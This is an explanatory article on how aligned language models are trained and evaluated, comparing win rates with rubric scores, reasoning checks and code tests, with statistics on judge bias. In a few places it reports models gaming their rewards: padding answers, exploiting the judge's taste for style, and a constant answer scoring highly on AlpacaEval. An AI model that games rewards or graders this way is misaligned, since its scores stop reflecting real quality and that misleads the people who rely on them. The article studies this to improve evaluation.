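# Evaluating Aligned Language Models Beyond Win Rates: Reasoning Quality and Code Correctness

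## Alignment training and the ways its results are measured

An aligned language model is one that developers have trained further, after its initial training on text, to give answers that people prefer or that follow written principles. ChatGPT and Claude are examples. To test whether the further training worked, developers often compare two models' answers to the same request. A person may choose the better answer, or developers may use a judge model, which is a language model that compares or scores other models' answers. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

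A win rate reduces the assessment of each answer to a single verdict. For more detail, a grader can score the answer on named qualities, check its reasoning line by line or, if it is a program, run it. How well a model scores on each measure depends a good deal on what its training rewarded.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust its numerical weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This trains the model to produce likely continuations, whether or not they are true. The resulting base model is therefore more likely to continue text than to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz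 questions in the training text usually appear next to other quiz questions.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model to respond to requests. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as teaching format and the basics of following instructions. The training loss measures only how much probability the model gives to the demonstrator's next token, so it doesn't measure whether the model's own answers would be correct.

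Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person or a judge model has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a numerical score, to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model is accurate.

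The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The extra training also took little computation. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, puts the reinforcement learning for the largest version at 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. The reinforcement learning figure does not include the cost of paying the labelers.

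Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can read a score for an answer y to a prompt x off the language model itself:

score(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels in comparisons between two answers.) With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twice as probable scores about 0.07. Training widens the gap between the preferred answer's score and the rejected answer's, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.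 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that because DPO compares whole answers, a long chain of steps with one mistake is rejected as a whole.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest kind of training, lets a model attempt a task, checks the outcome automatically and makes successful attempts more likely. Lambert and co-workers coined the name in 2024. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the checks used for those models. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of test cases; the team tried both a reward equal to the share of tests passed and a reward of 1 only for passing every test. For requests with explicit constraints, such as a required first letter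 for every sentence, the answer earns 1 if it meets them all. Open-ended chat can't be checked this way, so a judge model gives a score between 0 and 1.

Developers now mix these stages freely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two specialist models, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment. Each goes through short supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and a single final model learns from both. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), one stage of reinforcement learning optimizes for reward model scores, automatic checks and task success at once. A typical finished model has therefore been shaped by several graders, so "trained with RLHF" seldom describes its training fully.

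### What the reward favours

Preference training and win rates both depend on which of two answers somebody likes better, so the training should raise win rates. Lambert says the preference stage of Tülu 3, an earlier open model, substantially raised its scores on Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, and on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model votes instead. Other skills also improved. But Lambert notes that the preferred answer in a training pair is often incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternative, which may also be wrong. Xiao and colleagues add that RLHF and DPO can both push a model towards shortcuts, such as length and style, that earn reward without serving the intended purpose. Win rates are therefore the first measure to question when a model has just been through preference training.

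Ettinger and colleagues published scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after each training stage. The AlpacaEval figure below is a win rate corrected for length. LiveCodeBench and HumanEvalPlus are sets of programming problems with tests, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems with known answers.

| Score (%) | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
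|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |

DPO almost doubled the win rate but barely changed the LiveCodeBench score (the drop of 1.2 points may well be noise). The last stage, which included running tests on the model's code, added 10.7 points on LiveCodeBench while the win rate fell by 2.4, so someone who looked only at the win rate would have stopped after DPO.

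The MATH result suggests that preference training can improve more than style, though. The score rose 14.5 points in the same stage that greatly raised the win rate. The Olmo team built many of its preference pairs by matching a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, so the answers differed in ability as well as style. InstructGPT's results were also mixed. Türkoğlu reports that on summaries and question answering it added information absent from the supplied text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but its scores on some public language tests fell, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax.

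Automatic checks can also make a model look better than it is, because they may check the wrong thing or leave something out. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the accuracy that mattered fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. When the Olmo team trained a model only on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable constraints, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this trade-off. The rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without supervised fine-tuning, covered the final answer and the format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but the rewards did not grade the steps leading to the answer.

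Scores on named criteria are vulnerable in the same way once developers train on them. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained on HealthBench and PRBench, two benchmarks whose graders mark answers in medicine, law and finance against written criteria. A good HealthBench score means less for a model that was trained on HealthBench grading.

Even when training rewards correct code, the model may not write more of it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports results for Code Llama models trained with iterative DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, labelled by test cases. On one group of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate fell from 30.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 20.9% after iterative DPO. Reinforcement learning with test results as the reward left it at 29.4%. For the 13-billion-parameter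 model, the pass rates were 33.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 33.0% after iterative DPO and 36.4% after reinforcement learning. Knowing what a training stage rewards gives good reason to doubt a measure, but only testing can confirm whether the doubt is justified.

### One request, four measures

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers stand in order. If there is an even number of them, it is the average of the two in the middle. One model gives Answer A:

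```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers.

    The median is the middle element of the sorted list.
    """
    # Step 1: sort a copy, so the original list stays unchanged
    ordered = sorted(values)

    # Step 2: find the position of the middle element
    middle = len(ordered) // 2

    # Step 3: return the element at that position
    return ordered[middle]
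```

Another gives Answer B:

```python
def median(xs):
    s, n = sorted(xs), len(xs)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Answer A is wrong because it returns a single element whatever the length of the list, so for four numbers it returns the third. Answer B averages the elements at two positions, which are the same position when the length is odd, and it is correct for both odd and even lengths.

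A voter with ten seconds will probably choose A because it has a description, numbered comments and readable names, and its flaw is in a case few people would think to check. The vote counts as a win for A's model, and enough votes like it produce a high win rate. A careful voter would choose B, so a win rate based on careful votes would reflect the right choice for this request. Either way, the vote records only which response won, not why.

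A criterion score is a score for one named quality of an answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria with points. If a rubric allows up to five points each for correctness, readability and explanation, a grader who notices the even case might give A 2, 5 and 5, and B 5, 3 and 1. The correctness score reflects A's error, but A still wins on total points by 12 to 9. Counting correctness double makes it a tie at 14, and counting it triple puts B ahead by 19 to 16. A grader who overlooks the even case would give A full marks for correctness, and the scores would look just as precise.

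A reasoning trace is the series of steps a model writes out before or with its final answer. Suppose A came with this trace: sort the list; the middle element is the median; return it. Someone checking each step would find that the second is false for lists of even length, such as [1, 2, 3, 4], which have no middle element. This would identify the mistaken assumption behind the fault without running any code. But B, the better answer, came with no reasoning, so the checker would have no steps to examine. Türkoğlu observes that a readable explanation can help someone inspect an answer but does not independently verify it.

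An execution-based test runs the program and compares its output with the expected result. On [1, 2, 3], both answers return 2. On [1, 2, 3, 4], where the result should be 2.5, A returns 3 and B returns 2.5. If A were an attempt in Olmo's training, its comments would not affect its reward. It would receive half the reward under the rule based on the share of tests passed, and none under the rule that requires passing every test.

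However, the tests have to be well chosen. A tester who wrote only the first test would have accepted A, a false pass. One who compared printed text would have rejected B for returning 2.0 instead of 2, a false fail. Neither test measures readability, and a beginner would find A much easier to follow, which might matter to the person who asked.

The median example suits the finer measures because it has a right answer, and a list of four numbers is enough to expose the wrong one. Many other requests are harder to check. A condolence letter, for example, can't be run like code, and anyone writing a rubric for one must first decide what makes it good, whereas a reader can compare two letters and pick one. Votes are also quick and need no reference answer. So when do finer measures show something about an aligned model that a win rate does not, and what are their drawbacks? Graders and tests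 are sometimes wrong, and rubrics and tests take effort to write. The results also depend on evaluators' choices, such as the weight on correctness that decided which answer won in the median example.

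## How a win rate is computed and what it establishes

A win rate also depends on evaluators' choices, which are hard to see in the final number. Before counting wins, an evaluator must choose the prompts, the opponent and the judge, and decide how to handle ties. Evaluators who choose differently can report quite different win rates for the same model.

### From prompts to a percentage

AlpacaEval uses a fixed set of 805 instructions. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the benchmark's developers chose them to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. Arena has no fixed set because voters write their own prompts. A win rate is an average over prompts, so it depends on the mix. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons when asked to write letters and 30% when asked to write programs. Its overall win rate is 54% if four in five prompts ask for letters and the rest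 ask for programs, but 45% if the prompts are split evenly.

AlpacaEval 2 compares every model with the same opponent, GPT-4-Turbo, while Arena draws two models for each vote. With a fixed opponent, a new model needs only one set of comparisons. To test how much the choice of opponent matters, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 20 models with one another on AlpacaEval's prompts. They then ranked the models 20 times, each time by win rate against a different one of the 20. Only 20% of the models held the same rank in every list, though an average of 61% kept their rank between any two lists. Models with nearly equal win rates swap places easily, so these changes are less worrying than they may seem. They found no case in which model A beat B overall, B beat C, and C beat A.

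The judge then compares the two answers to each prompt. If the judge is a model, an evaluator can record the probability the model gave to each answer being better, so that a slight preference counts as, for example, 0.55 instead of a full win.

Judge models often favour an answer because of its position, so careful evaluators run each comparison in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives an answer 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the answer scores 0.6. Xu and colleagues did this with two judges on groups of three models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order reversed at least one preference within the group on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent. Averaging tended to bring GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores close to 0.5, which removes the bias but leaves little information about which answer was better. Both judges are now old,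 but the check takes only a second call to the judge and is still worth making.

A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose 100 comparisons produce 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives 55%, dropping the ties gives 56%, and counting only outright wins gives 45%. The choice matters a good deal on Arena, where voters can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad".

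The last step is an average over the n prompts:

win rate = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Each w is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually ½ for a tie. Alternatively, w is the judge's probability of a win, averaged over both orders of the two responses.

### How precise the percentage is

Another sample of prompts would have given a somewhat different win rate. A 95% interval shows how different. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages, contains every true win rate p for which the observed one lies within 1.96 standard errors, where one standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for the two ends gives

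( p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with p̂ for the observed win rate and z = 1.96. For 55 wins in 100, the interval runs from about 45% to 64%, so the result is compatible with a model that loses slightly more often than it wins. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, 55% is known to within about 3.4 points, which is enough to show that the model beats its opponent. An observed 55% needs about 385 comparisons before its interval excludes 50%, and an observed 51% needs about 9,600. A leaderboard gap of one point on 805 prompts therefore means very little.

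Evaluators also use the bootstrap, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes for win rates. A program randomly draws a new set of judgments from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small evaluations and warns against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items because its intervals are often miscalibrated at that size. Arawjo also cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

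These intervals account for the uncertainty that comes from sampling prompts. If an evaluator judges 100 prompts with the responses in both orders, treating the 200 verdicts as independent makes the interval too narrow, because they come from only 100 prompts.

They also take the judge's verdicts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out what happens when a judge model sometimes disagrees with people. Let θ be the win rate that people would give. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge reports a win where people see one, and q₀ the same probability for losses. On average the judge then reports

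(q₀ + q₁ − 1)·θ + (1 − q₀)

If the judge agrees with people on 80% of wins and 80% of losses, a true win rate of 65% comes out as 59%. Equal error rates like these pull every win rate towards 50%, so a real improvement looks smaller than it is. Unequal error rates can be worse because they can favour one of two models that people consider equal. For example, a judge that agrees with people on 90% of wins and 70% of losses gives a win rate of 60% for such a pair. Adding prompts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong win rate.

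An evaluator can correct the error by solving the formula for θ, but must first estimate q₀ and q₁ from pairs that people have also judged, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the observed win rate is again 55% on 805 prompts, and 200 such pairs, half of them wins, give an estimate of 0.8 for both q₀ and q₁. The corrected win rate is about 58%, but the margin of error grows from 3.4 points to about 11, so the result no longer rules out a tie.

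Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Arena comparisons for six older models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes to measure its errors. The correction reduced the bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. Using the human votes alone gave a more precise estimate on Arena than correcting the judge did. This was true for all seven judge models tested, even assuming unlimited judged comparisons. Correcting the judge was the better use of the votes on AlpacaEval, where the judge agreed with people more often.

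### One score per model

Win rates against different opponents aren't comparable, since 55% against a strong model may be a better result than 80% against a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model, introduced above as the usual basis of reward models, puts all competitors on one scale. It gives each model i a score s_i and sets

logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score measures how good a model is only relative to the others. Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds.

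The log-odds that one model beats another equal the difference between their scores, so log-odds add along a chain of models and odds multiply. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, and B beats C 70% of the time, which is odds of 2.33. The predicted odds that A beats C are then 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, or a 78% win rate, even if there are no votes between A and C. The 129 models in Arena's public log of votes up to August 2024 form 8,256 possible pairs, and 129 scores give a prediction for every pair.

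But the prediction can be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have scored 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 0.72. The team still recommends Bradley-Terry scores over a fixed opponent, provided that every model meets every other. After a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is small for 20 models, and a full tournament requires far more comparisons than a single opponent. The team also proposes a schedule with fewer matchups, which picks opponents near a new model's level. Each new model then needs about five matchups to be placed in a table of 20.

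### The case for win rates

The best argument for judging aligned models by win rate is a theorem. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) consider how to grade a model using preference data, which consist of prompts, pairs of answers and a mark on the better answer in each pair. In principle, the grade could be any number calculated from the model, the prompts, the opponent and the preferences. They require the grade to meet two conditions.

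They call one of these conditions preference-consistency. It covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have one fixed answer. The grade must then rise whenever the probability that people prefer the model's answer rises. The grade need not equal that probability and can be any strictly increasing function of it, which they call h. Without this condition, a model could earn a high grade by always giving the answer that people like less.

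The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires the overall grade to weight each kind of prompt by how often it occurs. If 80% of the prompts ask for letters and 20% for programs, the overall grade must be 0.8 times the grade on letters plus 0.2 times the grade on programs. The model's answers and the opponent's must also be weighted by how often each gives them. Otherwise the grade would give some prompts more weight than their frequency, or give a model too much credit for good answers it hardly ever produces.

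The result follows by breaking the grade into pieces. Any collection of prompts is a mixture of single prompts, so the overall grade is a weighted average of grades on single prompts. A model that sometimes gives one answer to a prompt and sometimes another is a mixture of models that each give only one, so the grade splits again, and splitting the opponent's answers in the same way leaves only the simplest case. There, preference-consistency says that the grade is h of the preference probability. Putting the pieces back together gives

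grade = Σ P(x) · P(y | x) · P(y₀ | x) · h( p(x, y, y₀) )

The sum runs over all prompts x, answers y from the model and answers y₀ from the opponent. The term p(x, y, y₀) is the probability that people prefer y to y₀. If h leaves this probability unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary win rate. Any grade that meets both conditions is therefore a win rate, up to the choice of h.

The theorem excludes some measures that developers use, such as the loss that DPO minimizes. Suppose the training pairs contain only two answers to a prompt. A model can learn to rank them correctly while moving most of its probability to a third answer that people dislike, so its DPO loss improves even as its win rate falls. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers should choose among saved versions of a model by win rate rather than loss.

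There is also good evidence that comparisons are steadier over time than grades for single answers. Chen and colleagues analyzed the 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated releases and models with published weights. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared when they compared voters with their own earlier votes, and it remained after they controlled for the kind of prompt. People had apparently become harder to please as better models came out. Yet among votes that chose one answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. It fell in the first months of the data, which begin in May 2023, but there were few votes and few models then. A verdict of "acceptable" from 2023 is therefore hard to compare with one from 2024, while a preference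 between two given models is much easier to compare.

Win rates from judge models can also closely match human rankings. *RainbowPO* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rates and Arena. AlpacaEval uses 805 prompts and needs no new human votes, so it can substitute fairly well for Arena's very large public vote, at least for ranking models that differ a lot.

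### What the theorem leaves open

Zhang and Ranganath limit their conclusion to evaluation "based on preference data alone". In the median example, if 70% of voters prefer the well-commented but wrong Answer A, every grade that satisfies preference-consistency must put A above B. Testing the code would put B first. That ranking violates preference-consistency, but only because it uses information that the voters lacked or ignored. The theorem shows how to summarize preferences faithfully. Whether people prefer correct answers is a separate, factual question, and the answer may differ between a letter and a program.

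The choice of h can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and people prefer one model's answers to the opponent's with probability 0.99 on the first prompt and 0.30 on the second. That model's ordinary win rate is 64.5%. A second model, preferred with probability 0.65 on both prompts, has a slightly higher win rate of 65%. If h is the logit, however, the first model's grade is 1.87 and the second's is 0.62, so the first ranks higher. Both ways of grading satisfy the theorem. The logit version is relevant in practice because, under the Bradley-Terry model, it ranks models in the same order as the average reward that RLHF tries to raise.

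One can also reject prevalence-consistency. Someone who cares mainly about rare disasters won't want a grade that weights prompts purely by how often they occur. If one prompt in a thousand draws a dangerous answer from a model, that answer can lower the model's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however bad it is. A defender of win rates can reply that the theorem allows any set of prompts, so an evaluator who knows in advance which prompts are dangerous can fill the set with them.

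Finally, the theorem assumes that voters always mark one of the two answers as better, so it excludes the verdict that neither is good enough. Even a high win rate therefore doesn't establish that users find the answers acceptable. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. But voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because users' standards had risen roughly enough to offset the improvement in the models.

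### When the two models are relatives

The theorem supports a win rate against a stated opponent. It does not require the Bradley-Terry model, which adds the assumption that one score per model can predict every matchup. There is an old reason to expect this assumption to fail for similar competitors. Two recordings of the same piece differ in only a few details, so listeners choose between them on those details, and the better recording wins more often than its general popularity would suggest. When listeners compare either recording with a completely different piece, they choose mostly by taste.

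Language models have many near-copies, and Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the idea on 1.8 million Arena votes. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry equation:

logit P(i beats j) = k · (s_i − s_j)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A value above 1 means that votes between two models are more lopsided than their scores imply. The team labelled the pairs using public information about the models' origins before looking at any votes, and dropped ties from the main analysis.

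| Relation between the two models | Multiplier k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Chance in the direct votes accounts for only about one point either way, too little to explain the 4.4-point gap.

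The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only 17 pairs in the data are versions of one model. When the team counted ties as half a win, the multiplier fell to 1.19 for versions and 1.10 for sizes. A smaller set of votes from 2025, on newer models, gave 1.24 for versions and 1.15 for sizes. The 2025 results as a whole differ clearly from plain Bradley-Terry, although some of the individual multipliers could be 1. In that set, votes were more decisive between models whose answers were worded more alike, and once the team accounted for wording, family relations added almost nothing. In the 2024 votes with public answers, family relations still helped predict the result.

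None of this distorts the leaderboard much. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for family relations between models, scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores.

The failure matters more to a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one. It probably applies to a model before and after preference training, since the two versions differ in little besides the last stage of training. If so, leaderboard scores would tend to understate the difference between them. The remedy is to compare the two directly. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between related models to within 3 points. With votes against other opponents, an error of 2.5 points remained no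 matter how many votes the team added.

### What a tie means

Related models also tie more often. Voters named no winner in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model and 43% of those between different sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. This is odd if the remaining votes are unusually lopsided, and it raises the question of what a tie means.

Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, as is usual, treats it as a sign that the two models are equally good. If a model that should win 78% of the time gets a tie, its score goes down and its opponent's goes up. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two older alternatives, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, which give ties their own probability. Both make a tie more likely the closer the two scores are, so they also link ties to equal ability.

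Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubted that link in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They used three sets of Arena votes, on text, search and images, in which 30% to 40% of comparisons were draws. Four rating systems went through each set chronologically, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. The team ran this once with all updates and once with no update after a draw. Skipping the updates improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and data, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference. The gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 46.3% to 47.3% for Bradley-Terry ratings on the search data.

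To study what leads to draws, the team then had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the least subjective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made hardly any difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, and the voter has no reason to prefer either answer.

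Both sets of findings make sense if a tie mostly means that the two answers were alike. Easy factual questions produce similar answers, and so do related models. Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs of related models tied more often than pairs of unrelated models with similar score gaps, a difference that equal ability alone would not explain. But a tie can also mean that both answers were equally bad, and some data sets don't distinguish these ties from the others. If evaluators publish the numbers of wins, losses, ties and "both are bad" votes, readers can see how much of a 55% win rate comes from answers people preferred and how much comes from the rule for counting ties.

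## Why a win rate can rise while correctness does not

A model's win rate can rise with no gain in correctness even if the judge never prefers a wrong answer to a right one. Suppose two models answer the same prompts. On 10% of the prompts only the first model is right, on another 10% only the second is right, and on the remaining 80% both are right or both are wrong. A judge who always picks a correct answer over an incorrect one gives each model a win on 10% of the prompts. On the other 80%, the judge has to choose on other grounds. If the first model writes more attractively and wins 65% of those comparisons, its overall win rate is 62%, although the two models are equally accurate. It would still win 57% if it were less accurate than the second model, with only the first right on 5% of prompts and only the second right on 15%.

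Real judges also make mistakes, and preference training rewards whatever wins their votes. The extra wins may come from longer answers, a more attractive style or more convincing arguments for wrong answers. Developers can also raise a leaderboard score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

### Length

People and judge models often prefer the longer of two answers. This is sometimes reasonable, since a longer answer may cover more, but a model can also pad its answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of padding by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with itself. Against its own standard answers, it won 22.9% of the time when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

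They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

logit P(model wins) = model term + φ · tanh(d / s) + instruction term

The model term is the model's general advantage over the opponent. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off at 1, so extra words count for less once an answer is much longer than the other. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others.

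A program fits these terms to the judge's verdicts. It then sets the length term to zero, calculates the probability of a win on each of the 805 prompts and averages the results. The average estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the opponent's. Suppose the other two terms are zero, φ is 0.6 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds are 0.46 and the model wins 61% of the time. Without the length term, it wins 50% of the time. An answer three standard deviations longer would win 64% of the time, so most of the gain comes from the first standard deviation of extra length.

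The correction worked well against simple padding, shrinking the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. A 2023 version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models that had been through RLHF fell the most, which fits the suspicion that developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. But the closer match with Arena doesn't show that the corrected win rate tracks correctness, because Arena's voters may focus on surface features, as Dubois and colleagues note.

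The regression can also inflate the win rate. The team took answers from GPT-4 and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected 3.7%.

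Length control adjusts a win rate only for length, so anything else that sways the judge still affects the score unless someone adds a term for it. Giving the same answer to every request once reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. In the median example, a hurried voter could still choose Answer A for its numbered comments even if filler made the correct Answer B just as long.

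Newer judge models differ in how much length affects them. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs of answers, each made up of an answer and a version of it expanded to about 2.8 times its length. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores may be noise.

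*Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges, including models released up to April 2026, and reports a length bias below 0.011 across the group. That test used one set of instructions for pairwise comparison. The two studies used different material, so the problem may not have gone away, but evaluators should now test whether a judge favours long answers rather than assume it does.

### Style

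In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined what else judge models reward. They used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge compares each model's answer with a fixed opponent's. They had the judge give an overall verdict and a preference on each of five criteria. Across the models tested, and averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

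A correlation that close to 1 is hard to interpret because the same judge gave both the style preference and the overall verdict, and may have picked a winner first and then marked style to match. Correctness also correlates strongly with the verdict, so these figures alone don't show that the judge ignored errors.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the answers. The researchers took all the answers from the top-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and changed one aspect of them at a time. They inserted the factual errors themselves, changing one important fact per answer, and told GPT-4o mini to make the other changes without altering the facts.

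| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The losses are relative, so a model that began at 50 would score 43.5 if every answer contained a factual error and 2 if every answer were sarcastic. The comparison depends on how severe each change was. The sarcasm was meant to be obnoxious, and many people would reject such an answer too, whereas a long answer with one wrong fact may still be useful. The team used GPT-4o mini as the judge to save money, and a stronger judge might have caught more of the errors. Even so, a 13% loss is very small when every answer contains an important mistake.

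Feuer and colleagues also compared leaderboards. For eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Arena's but at only 0.51 with those of LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions have known answers. LiveBench and HELM, another benchmark of that kind, correlated at 0.94. These correlations suggest that some leaderboards measure preference and others correctness, but with only eight models, the difference between 0.81 and 0.51 could be chance. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96 for the first and from about −0.3 to 0.9 for the second. The team responded by building SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers.

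Some judge models from 2025 were still strongly biased towards certain formatting. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bold text and bullet points. The bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with the strongest bias chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The samples are small, but gaps this large are unlikely to be all noise.

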